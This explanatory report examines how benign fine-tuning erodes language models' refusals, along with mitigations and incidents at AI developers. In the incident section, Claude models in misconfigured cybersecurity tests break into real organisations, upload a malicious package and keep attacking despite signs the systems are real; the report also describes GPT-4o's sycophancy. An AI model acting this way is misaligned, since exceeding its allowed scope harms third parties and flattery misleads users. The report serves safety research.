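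They also made fine-tuned models begin every answer with a fixed apology, without any retraining. One version of Llama-3.1-8B had been trained on 10,000 extra refusals before its Alpaca training. With the apology, its rate of harmful compliance on the requests that Qi and colleagues wrote fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. For a version trained on only 256 extra refusals, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The second version sometimes still gave harmful help after apologising, so a refusal depends heavily, but not entirely, on its first words.

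This explanation does not fully account for the effect of training on school mathematics problems. Answers to these problems also begin by helping, yet training on them left refusals intact in six of the seven main models that Cao and colleagues tested. Perhaps a worked calculation is so unlike an answer to a harmful request that the habit of helping immediately does not transfer. Nobody has established which data change the opening of a model's answers enough to weaken refusals.

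### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. He, Xia and Henderson showed in 2024 how to find the riskiest ones by comparing gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's weights. The riskiest harmless examples push in nearly the same direction as harmful ones.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, 2026) trained two small models on either 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had picked out this way or 100 random ones. A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.70 with the selected examples and 1.76 with the random ones, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.68 and 2.92. With LoRA, the selected examples led to more harmful answers than the random ones for Qwen but not for Llama. He and colleagues had chosen the examples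 for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so some of the danger transfers between models.

Leaving out the riskiest training examples can limit how far refusals weaken, but a developer can't rely on it to prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance rose from 6.2% before training to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method, from a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues, gave 66.7%. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, the examples this second method selected as safest led to more harmful compliance than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

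### What survives inside the model

Cao and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation on all 138 of their fine-tuned models. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that scores such a state for harmfulness. The researchers trained probes on each original model's internal states for 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions with 288 new requests of each kind. Retraining a probe on each fine-tuned model would have shown only that information about harmfulness was still somewhere inside it.

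They took readings at two points. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last token before the answer, which belongs to the standard markers that chat software adds to show that it is the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer there. At each point they calculated

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) ÷ spread of the scores

and expressed it as a percentage of the original model's separation. The medians were:

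| Where the probe reads | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal held (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Last token before the answer | 38% | 87% |

At the end of the request, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Separation never fell below 97%, even in the Ministral-8B version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the averages shrank to 53% of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, which is close to the reported 0.38 but not identical because the figures are medians, and a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio.

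On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the bank-robbery request from the start of this report drifted from 1.02 to 0.52 after Alpaca training, but only to 1.01 after mathematics training. The size of the drift also varied widely between requests. In the same Alpaca model, a request for tools to harvest email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 and the model complied, while a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1 and the model refused.

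Some of the shrinkage is unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues ran the same test with a probe for the length of a request, and its separation just before the answer also fell, to 58% where refusal had weakened and 72% where it had held. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this position in general. But the separation for harmfulness tracked refusals much more closely. Within every model, each version with weakened refusals kept less of it than any version whose refusals had held.

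The result is encouraging for repair because the model still has the information about what counts as harmful. A developer only has to restore the link between that information and the first word of the answer. Cao and colleagues did not attempt this, and they do not claim that the drift causes the weaker refusals, since both could result from some other change.

The probes might also provide a warning that takes little compute, since a reading just before the answer requires no generated text and no judge. These readings rank the fine-tuned versions of one model fairly well by how much refusal they have lost, but they do not give a compliance rate, and the same reading can mean different things in different models. Using probes at the end of the request to detect harmful requests directly looks less promising. Even in the original models, the probes flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests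 from collections they had not been trained on.

### How an update can curve into refusals

The probe results don't explain why harmless training affects the mechanism behind refusals at all. Springer and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in February 2026, starting from evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model. In a 2024 study they cite, changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect.

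Such a small target ought to be easy to miss. If d of a model's n independent directions of change affect safety, a random update puts on average d/n of its squared length into them. With 1,000 sensitive directions out of 8 billion, that is one part in 8 million. Real updates are not random, though, and their direction changes during training. If training starts from weights θ* and runs for time t, the change in the weights is approximately

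θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

Here g is the gradient at the start and H is the curvature, or how the gradient changes as the weights move. The −t g term gives the initial direction and the t² term gives the bend. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, H g may have one.

Springer and colleagues prove their result for models that meet three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all the effect that small weight changes have on safe answers.
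2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the gradient of the new task has almost no component in those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The bend does have a component in them, with a strength of at least γ once weighted by sensitivity.

Movement into the sensitive directions then grows with t². The alignment loss, which is the average fall in the log-probability of the ideal safe answer, grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Ignoring smaller terms, the loss is at least γ²t⁴/8.

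A model with only two weights shows how this works. Let x have no effect on safety and let y be sensitive, so that the alignment loss is 2y². Suppose the new task has the training loss

L = −x − 0.2xy

and both weights start at zero. The slope along y is −0.2x, which is zero at first, so training begins by increasing x alone. As x grows, the slope along y becomes steeper and y starts to move. With x ≈ t, we get y ≈ 0.1t²:

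- t = 1: y = 0.1, alignment loss = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02
- t = 2: y = 0.4, alignment loss = 2 × 0.16 = 0.32

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. At t = 1, a typical safe answer is about 2% less likely than before, and at t = 2 it is 27% less likely. The general formula gives the same figures with γ = 0.4.

The example assumes that training moves in infinitely small steps, that the initial gradient misses y completely, that y's sensitivity never changes, and that higher-order terms are negligible. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a real model. The general proof subtracts an error term that grows with t³, and at small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1). The proof may therefore give no guarantee early in training, where the law is supposed to apply.

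Springer and colleagues derived the fourth-power law but did not measure it, and the available measurements give it mixed support. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points over 200 steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. Under a fourth-power law, the rise by step 25 would have been less than 0.01 points. This does not refute the law, because compliance is not the same quantity as log-probability and the law may stop applying before step 25.

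Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, did observe an accelerating decline in safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful answers. The model's safety score fell only from 5 to 4 during most of that movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This looks more like a sudden drop past a threshold than the steady acceleration in the theory, although the direction they tracked may differ from the sensitive ones.

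Fine-tuning also does not always cause damage. Springer and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run made their models more harmful, but their results include two exceptions. With LoRA, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries or on mathematics, against 1.11 before. The theory allows for this, since damage follows only if all three conditions hold. A developer therefore needs to know γ for a particular model and dataset, but calculating the necessary curvature still takes too much computation. A simpler score, based on how much a finished update overlaps with the sensitive directions, separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones after full fine-tuning but not after LoRA.

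### Disrupted routing

Guo and colleagues argued in September 2026 that a model learns to represent harmful content during its initial training, and that alignment then connects those representations to refusal. In their view, harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the representations in place.

Guo and colleagues' measurements support the first of the three geometric conditions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. They disagree with Springer and colleagues about where this sensitivity comes from. In the geometric account, an aligned model is highly sensitive from the start, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the sensitivity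 again near the output. In the last layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions.

To test for causation, they copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same harmful request. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal's lead over compliance. This is weaker evidence than it appears. A model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, so copying that state would restore most of the lead wherever the fault lay. Cao and colleagues found that the models with weakened refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, so the disruption probably starts well before the output.

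The two accounts are compatible. The geometry might explain how harmless updates affect the route, and the routing account describes what breaks when they do. The routing account has better evidence so far, because it fits the probe results and correctly implies that a little training should restore refusals.

### Safety examples

Preserving refusals during ordinary fine-tuning is easier than defending against hostile tampering. An attacker can delete a protective term from the training code, detach a patch or keep training until a defence fails. A developer who wants a better shopping assistant has no reason to do any of this, so the protection only has to survive training aimed at something else. But developers will not use it unless it adds little expense and leaves the assistant good at its job.

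The most direct method is to train on harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples add a reward for refusing, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Their timing makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 such examples before fine-tuning it on 100 examples from Alpaca, and harmful compliance still reached 59.6%, compared with 75.4% without the refusal examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal examples did not help: harmful compliance was 67.5% with them and 63.6% without.

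Safety examples worked far better when they came after the task training. Ten were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues did not test mixing safety examples into the task data, where the refusals would compete with the new task throughout training.

The repair appears to do little damage to the models' other abilities. The repaired Llama models mostly scored within about 4 points of their previous results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. But none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and an increase in such refusals is the most likely side effect of training only on refusals.

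### Gentler training

Developers can also limit how far fine-tuning disturbs the model. LoRA does this by restricting the form of the update. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) works differently. Before each update it shifts the weights slightly to a nearby point where the training error is higher, and it uses the gradient from there. This favours solutions in which small changes to the weights make little difference, at the price of a second gradient calculation for each step. Guo and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary full fine-tuning on Alpaca. The table shows harmful compliance in per cent:

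| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full with ASAM | 6.2 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full with ASAM | 7.3 | 32.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA prevented the damage in small training jobs and reduced it in large ones. ASAM helped the Qwen model in small jobs, but its benefit had disappeared by 5,000 examples.

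Full fine-tuning looks especially bad here because the training settings were aggressive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked would not deploy that model. With LoRA, the model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples. The large loss of general ability under full fine-tuning is a sign that the training was too aggressive. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive settings as well.

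### Projection and geometry-preserving training

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, edits the matrices that LoRA adds to a model. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned chat model's weights, and the difference indicates how alignment changed that layer. If the LoRA addition departs too far from the directions in that difference, SafeLoRA projects it onto them. For example, projecting an addition with 3 units along those directions and 4 units perpendicular to them would leave only the 3 units.

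The method works without safety examples or further training, but it requires the base model's weights, which some developers never publish. It may also discard something the new task needs. A threshold controls how readily the method intervenes, so the developer has to balance protection against performance.

Springer and colleagues argue that projection protects only temporarily, because training eventually curves back into the sensitive directions. This objection applies less to SafeLoRA, which can project the finished weight update and so remove unwanted movement from any stage of training. The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions themselves shifted during training, or that the difference between the base and chat models never captured them accurately.

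*RefusalGuard* applies a similar idea to internal states. It leaves all the original weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the states as the model runs. Before training, it identifies the directions in those states that are associated with refusal. It then minimises

task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

Edits in other directions incur no penalty, so the model can still learn the task. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with three harmless datasets, harmful compliance was much lower than with LoRA and accuracy slightly lower. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests:

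| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, *RefusalGuard* | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, *RefusalGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exam questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

A higher penalty weight λ preserves refusals better but lowers task performance. In a separate test, harmful compliance was 41% with no penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, the same as before training. Task performance was 78.1% with no penalty, 77.2% at λ = 0.1 and 74.9% at λ = 0.5.

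The benefit to a developer is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues found almost no harmful compliance after training the same Llama model with LoRA on the same mathematics and medical datasets. A developer with similar results would lose nearly 2 points of accuracy for almost no safety benefit. The case for *RefusalGuard* is stronger for training on general instructions, where both teams found serious damage. *RefusalGuard* also does not report how often the protected models refuse harmless requests.

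### Scoring examples before training

Wang and colleagues try to identify risky examples before any fine-tuning takes place. They first train two reference copies of the model, one on preferences for safe answers and the other on harmful answers. The change in weights from the original to each copy defines a safety direction and a danger direction. For each training example, they calculate the update that a single step on it would produce. The example's risk score is

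Σ [cos(update, danger) − cos(update, safety)]

where the sum runs over the parts of the model being trained, and the cosine measures how closely two directions agree. If an update has a cosine of 0.05 with the danger direction and 0.02 with the safety direction in one part, that part adds 0.03. Using cosines removes the effect of the update's size, which would otherwise give examples with short answers misleadingly high scores.

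Wang and colleagues report that the scores carry over to other models and model sizes, and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. A provider could therefore score a popular dataset once and publish the results.

Scoring the examples takes extra computation, mainly to train the two reference copies and calculate a gradient for every example. One of those copies is a deliberately harmful model, which somebody has to keep secure. If this scoring works like the earlier methods, removing the worst examples would reduce the damage without making the rest safe. Even the lowest-risk examples in the tests by Guo and colleagues pushed harmful compliance above 50%.

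### Patching a finished model

A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model has no control over how that person trained it. Han and Takahashi designed the Safety Direction Adapter for this situation. It is a small set of weight changes that a company can attach or remove without training. They compute a safety direction from the difference between the original aligned model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. The adapter amplifies the part of each layer's output that lies along this direction, by 20% in the small models. Extracting the direction takes one or two minutes on a single processor, and the same adapter fits every model derived from the same original.

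They judged it by the average of four scores, covering harmful requests, misuse for cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability. For the eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were:

- original chat model: 40.2
- derivatives: 36.1
- derivatives with the adapter: 38.4

The adapter recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost (before rounding), or about 55%. The score for harmful requests rose by 8.5 points and ended above the original model's, while acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1 points, so the 55% does not measure how much of the refusal behavior was recovered.

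The adapter recovered less for other base models, regaining 36% of the average loss for derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B and 10% for those of Llama-3.1-8B. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score fell slightly because the patched derivatives refused more harmless requests. The scores are also noisy, since all three judge models agreed on only 22% of the answers.

Han and Takahashi compared the adapter with two earlier patches on the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives. RESTA, which adds back a broader set of weight changes associated with safety, produced the same average gain as the adapter. It improved the score for harmful requests less, by 5.9 points, but slightly increased acceptance of harmless ones. SafetyLock, which adjusts internal states while the model runs, reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points and left the average lower than with no patch.

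A patch that raises the average score may not help every model. Three of the eight Llama derivatives scored worse overall with the adapter than without it. One, a chat model called Vikhr, lost 1.8 points. When Han and Takahashi recalculated the safety direction using ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts, Vikhr gained 0.5 points.

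## Incidents in which AI developers damaged their own safeguards

Companies that build leading AI models have also weakened their own safeguards by accident, although they have more expertise and better tests than most developers. Several have published accounts of what they changed, how they discovered the fault and what they did about it. Some faults came from training that altered the model itself, and others from changes to its surroundings, such as its standing instructions or the network it ran on.

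### A reversed sign and a missing dataset

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training language models to write text that people would rate highly. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recounts, they reorganised their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. In simplified form, training was supposed to maximise

r − βK

where r is the predicted human rating, K measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Reversing the whole expression would normally produce gibberish, because it rewards drift. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training maximised −r − βK. The model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

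The researchers had told their raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The bug made the training favor this text instead, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing an innocent opening. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished. The raters could not stop the run, so the paper suggests giving them something like the Andon cord, which workers in Toyota's factories pull to halt production. The plan was sound, but the researchers made an error in carrying it out, which changed the model in only one experimental run.

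While developing Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic forgot to include the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Early versions of the model then obeyed harmful system prompts. When testers told them to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they would order fentanyl and stolen identity information. Fortune (2025) reported that they would also help plan terrorist attacks.

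Anthropic discovered the omission while investigating this behaviour, and restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. Comparing the planned training data with the data used might have revealed the omission sooner. But Anthropic did test the model with harmful system prompts, and without those tests the weakness might have reached customers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a different training error that affected several Claude models and that a few hours of checking could probably have revealed.

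### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

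An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer wins:

- candid: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45

With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, even though neither signal has changed.

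OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and launched the update.

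By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The fault had lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI damaged the model by mistake. It followed its release process, but the process could not detect this kind of damage. The testers' doubts were mainly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so those doubts do not clearly show recklessness. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when other results look good.

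### Changes to Grok's instructions and code

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, malfunctioned badly twice in 2025 after changes to the instructions or code around the model. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

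xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said that it had reversed the change, and that whoever made it had got round the required review of changes to the prompt. If so, it was a violation.

The person's intent is disputed. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said in a story carried by Newsday (2025) that somebody had evidently hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear too often. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug, but worried that the people controlling Grok might be adding their own opinions. The replies echoed views Musk has often expressed. By xAI's own account, the political response was deliberate, so only its appearance in unrelated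 conversations could count as careless.

xAI had already had a warning. In February someone had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and the co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and promised further checks so that employees could not change them without review.

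Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot. It said the update was separate from the language model and had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update contained "deprecated code", which made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. Including deprecated code in an update would be a slip or a lapse.

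That may not be the whole explanation. xAI also removed a directive from Grok's prompt on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. xAI may have written the directive on purpose and misjudged its effect. Whichever explanation is right, testing the updated bot on conversations containing extremist posts might have exposed the problem.

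### Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the open internet. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this false statement to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, and reports that neither company knew the connection was open.

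The models attacked real organisations as a result. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. Credentials from one of those systems gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure.

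According to Anthropic, nobody had checked every possible route to the internet before the tests began or monitored the logs in real time, and neither company had reviewed the records thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day and identified three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

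In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. At least one open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It has since added monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside partners.

The misunderstanding was a mistake, since both companies relied on a false belief about the network, though whoever configured the connection may also have made a slip or lapse. The error changed the models' environment but not the models themselves. Anthropic had also run the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, to measure what they could do unaided. Removing the filters was non-malicious, but it was safe only while the network stayed sealed. The open connection was a latent condition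 that became dangerous when a model searched for another way to complete its task.

The models' share of the blame is less clear. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. In September it withdrew its claim that the models had simply believed the internet was part of the simulation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within its record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

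A separate incident supports that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. But Anthropic also believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Developers test models in isolation because they do not yet know how the models will behave, so a model's bad behaviour does not excuse the open connection.

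### A model that Microsoft could not recall

The fine-tuning experiments mostly concern developers who adapt someone else's model, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2. A Microsoft team published the model's weights in April 2024. The largest version was a fine-tuned copy of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The WizardLM team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new process well and had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing. The omission was a lapse if the team forgot the test, or a mistake if it did not know that the rule applied.

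Microsoft deleted the model within hours, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded copies elsewhere. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. The deletion also drew attention to the model, and according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Reddit users clamoured for it because they presumed it was toxic.

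WizardLM-2 may not have been unusually toxic. OctoAI, which sold access to the model, had another company test it, and it scored 98.33 out of 100, better than the 89.46 for the version of Mixtral that Microsoft had started from. That comparison favors WizardLM-2 because the starting version was a base model that had not been trained for chat. OctoAI also gives a score of 92.93 for an older Mixtral chat model, but the nine category scores it lists for that model average 98.5, almost the same as WizardLM-2's score. The results therefore give no sign that Microsoft's fine-tuning made the model unusually toxic, but they do not establish how readily it would help with a crime. Microsoft's process for checking the model before release definitely failed, and the company did not know whether the model was safe when it published the weights.

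OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all its users in about a day because the model ran on its own servers. Microsoft reacted faster, but it could withdraw only its own copy and could not have made anyone switch to a corrected version.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The table classifies each case. The error types are judgements based on incomplete public accounts.

| Case | What changed | Likely error | How long it lasted |
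|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reversed reward, 2019 | Model | Slip | One training run |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Model, published without a required test | Lapse or mistake | Hours online, but copies remain |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model | Mistake | About five days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Surroundings | Violation, with intent disputed | A few hours |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Model | Lapse | Fixed during development |
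| Grok, July 2025 | Surroundings | Slip, lapse or mistake | 16 hours, according to xAI |
| Claude cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Surroundings | Mistake, possibly with a slip or lapse | At least six months |

These cases show that skilled developers make such errors and that a company's normal checks can miss them. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counts the errors that developers don't notice or don't report, or the changes that go well.

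Even Anthropic's unusually detailed figures do not solve this problem. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. This is the rate of break-ins, not of configuration errors, since a single error can affect many runs and most runs with an open connection may do no harm. It also understates the rate of break-ins, because the review missed the January incident.

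The sample is biased towards faults that were easy to notice. Users could see that GPT-4o flattered them and that Grok praised Hitler, and downloaders noticed when WizardLM-2 disappeared. Weakened refusals are much harder to notice. The companies in the table also had staff who could investigate faults, and the public expected them to explain what had happened. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and never tests its refusals would not know of any damage to report.

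## Whether the laboratory comparison holds

The case for taking careless modification seriously borrows from laboratory safety and runs in four steps:

1. Trained, well-meaning laboratory workers regularly breach safeguards.
2. People who modify AI models weaken safeguards at least as often.
3. A weakened refusal sometimes leads to harm.
4. Careless modification therefore deserves its own place in risk assessment, separate from deliberate misuse.

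The first step is well supported. The second depends on how one counts, there is little evidence for the third, and the fourth requires an assumption that doesn't follow from the other three.

### Breaches by laboratory workers

Accident records from the US and Canada support the first premise for each country's laboratories taken together. But the 2024 Canadian rate was about one confirmed exposure incident per licence holder every 15 years, so "regularly" does not describe the average laboratory.

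Canadian laboratories must also report much smaller problems, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, including a missing pathogen, a pathogen produced by accident, and a shipment of a security-sensitive agent that is more than 24 hours late. Most such events harm nobody, so they are evidence of how often safeguards fail, not of how much damage follows.

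Most laboratory breaches, such as needle-sticks, do not involve modifying anything. The closest counterparts to fine-tuning are cases in which staff altered or neglected a safeguard, such as the missing filter at Sverdlovsk and the leaking pipes at Pirbright. These cases are well documented but few, and nobody has calculated a rate for them. The laboratory record is therefore good evidence that training and good intentions do not prevent breaches, but weak evidence of how often people who alter a safeguard make a mistake.

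### Whether developers err as often

Fine-tuning looks far worse than laboratory work per attempt. At the overall rate Cao and colleagues found, 1,000 training runs would weaken refusals 609 times, whereas 1,000 pipetting steps produce between 1 and 26 errors. Even 1,000 training runs on narrow tasks would weaken refusals 63 times.

The comparison supports only the claim that one training run on general instructions is much more likely to damage a safeguard than one routine laboratory procedure is. Comparing people over a year gives different results depending on which errors are counted. Someone who performs 200 pipetting steps a day for 220 days makes at least 44 small errors, while a developer who fine-tunes four models at the 61% rate weakens two or three of them. But hardly any pipetting errors matter. If we count only exposures that led to health checks or treatment, the developer has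 the worse record, since fewer than 1% of the people approved to handle select agents had such an exposure in 2024.

The damage is careless only if nobody checks for it, and the evidence about checking is indirect. Han and Takahashi collected 3,353 public derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, filtered their documentation by keyword and used a language model to look for statements about safety in what remained. They found such statements for 324 derivatives (9.7%), and for 147 of 2,688 derivatives (5.5%) of four families of smaller models. These counts may miss developers who tested a model without documenting it, but they may also overstate testing, because a page that announces the removal of refusals can qualify as saying something about safety.

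*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared publicly available medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, while UltraMedical had become safer. The paper concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety, but only if developers design for it.

### From a weakened refusal to a loss

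Careless changes to AI systems have done damage. The open network connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests allowed Claude models to break into real organisations. But that was a fault in the test environment. None of the best-documented incidents at AI companies involved someone causing a loss with a model whose refusals had been weakened by ordinary fine-tuning.

Such a case would be hard to recognise. A victim of fraud rarely learns which chatbot wrote the message. An investigator who did identify the chatbot would still have to test it against the original model to learn whether fine-tuning had caused it to write the message.

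Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can create an opportunity for harm. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that training a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, to make it a clinical assistant, lowered its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. The model began to answer questions about making illegal substances. For harm to follow, someone has to ask such a question, get an answer accurate enough to use, and act on it. Nobody has measured how often all three happen.

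### Where models differ from pathogens

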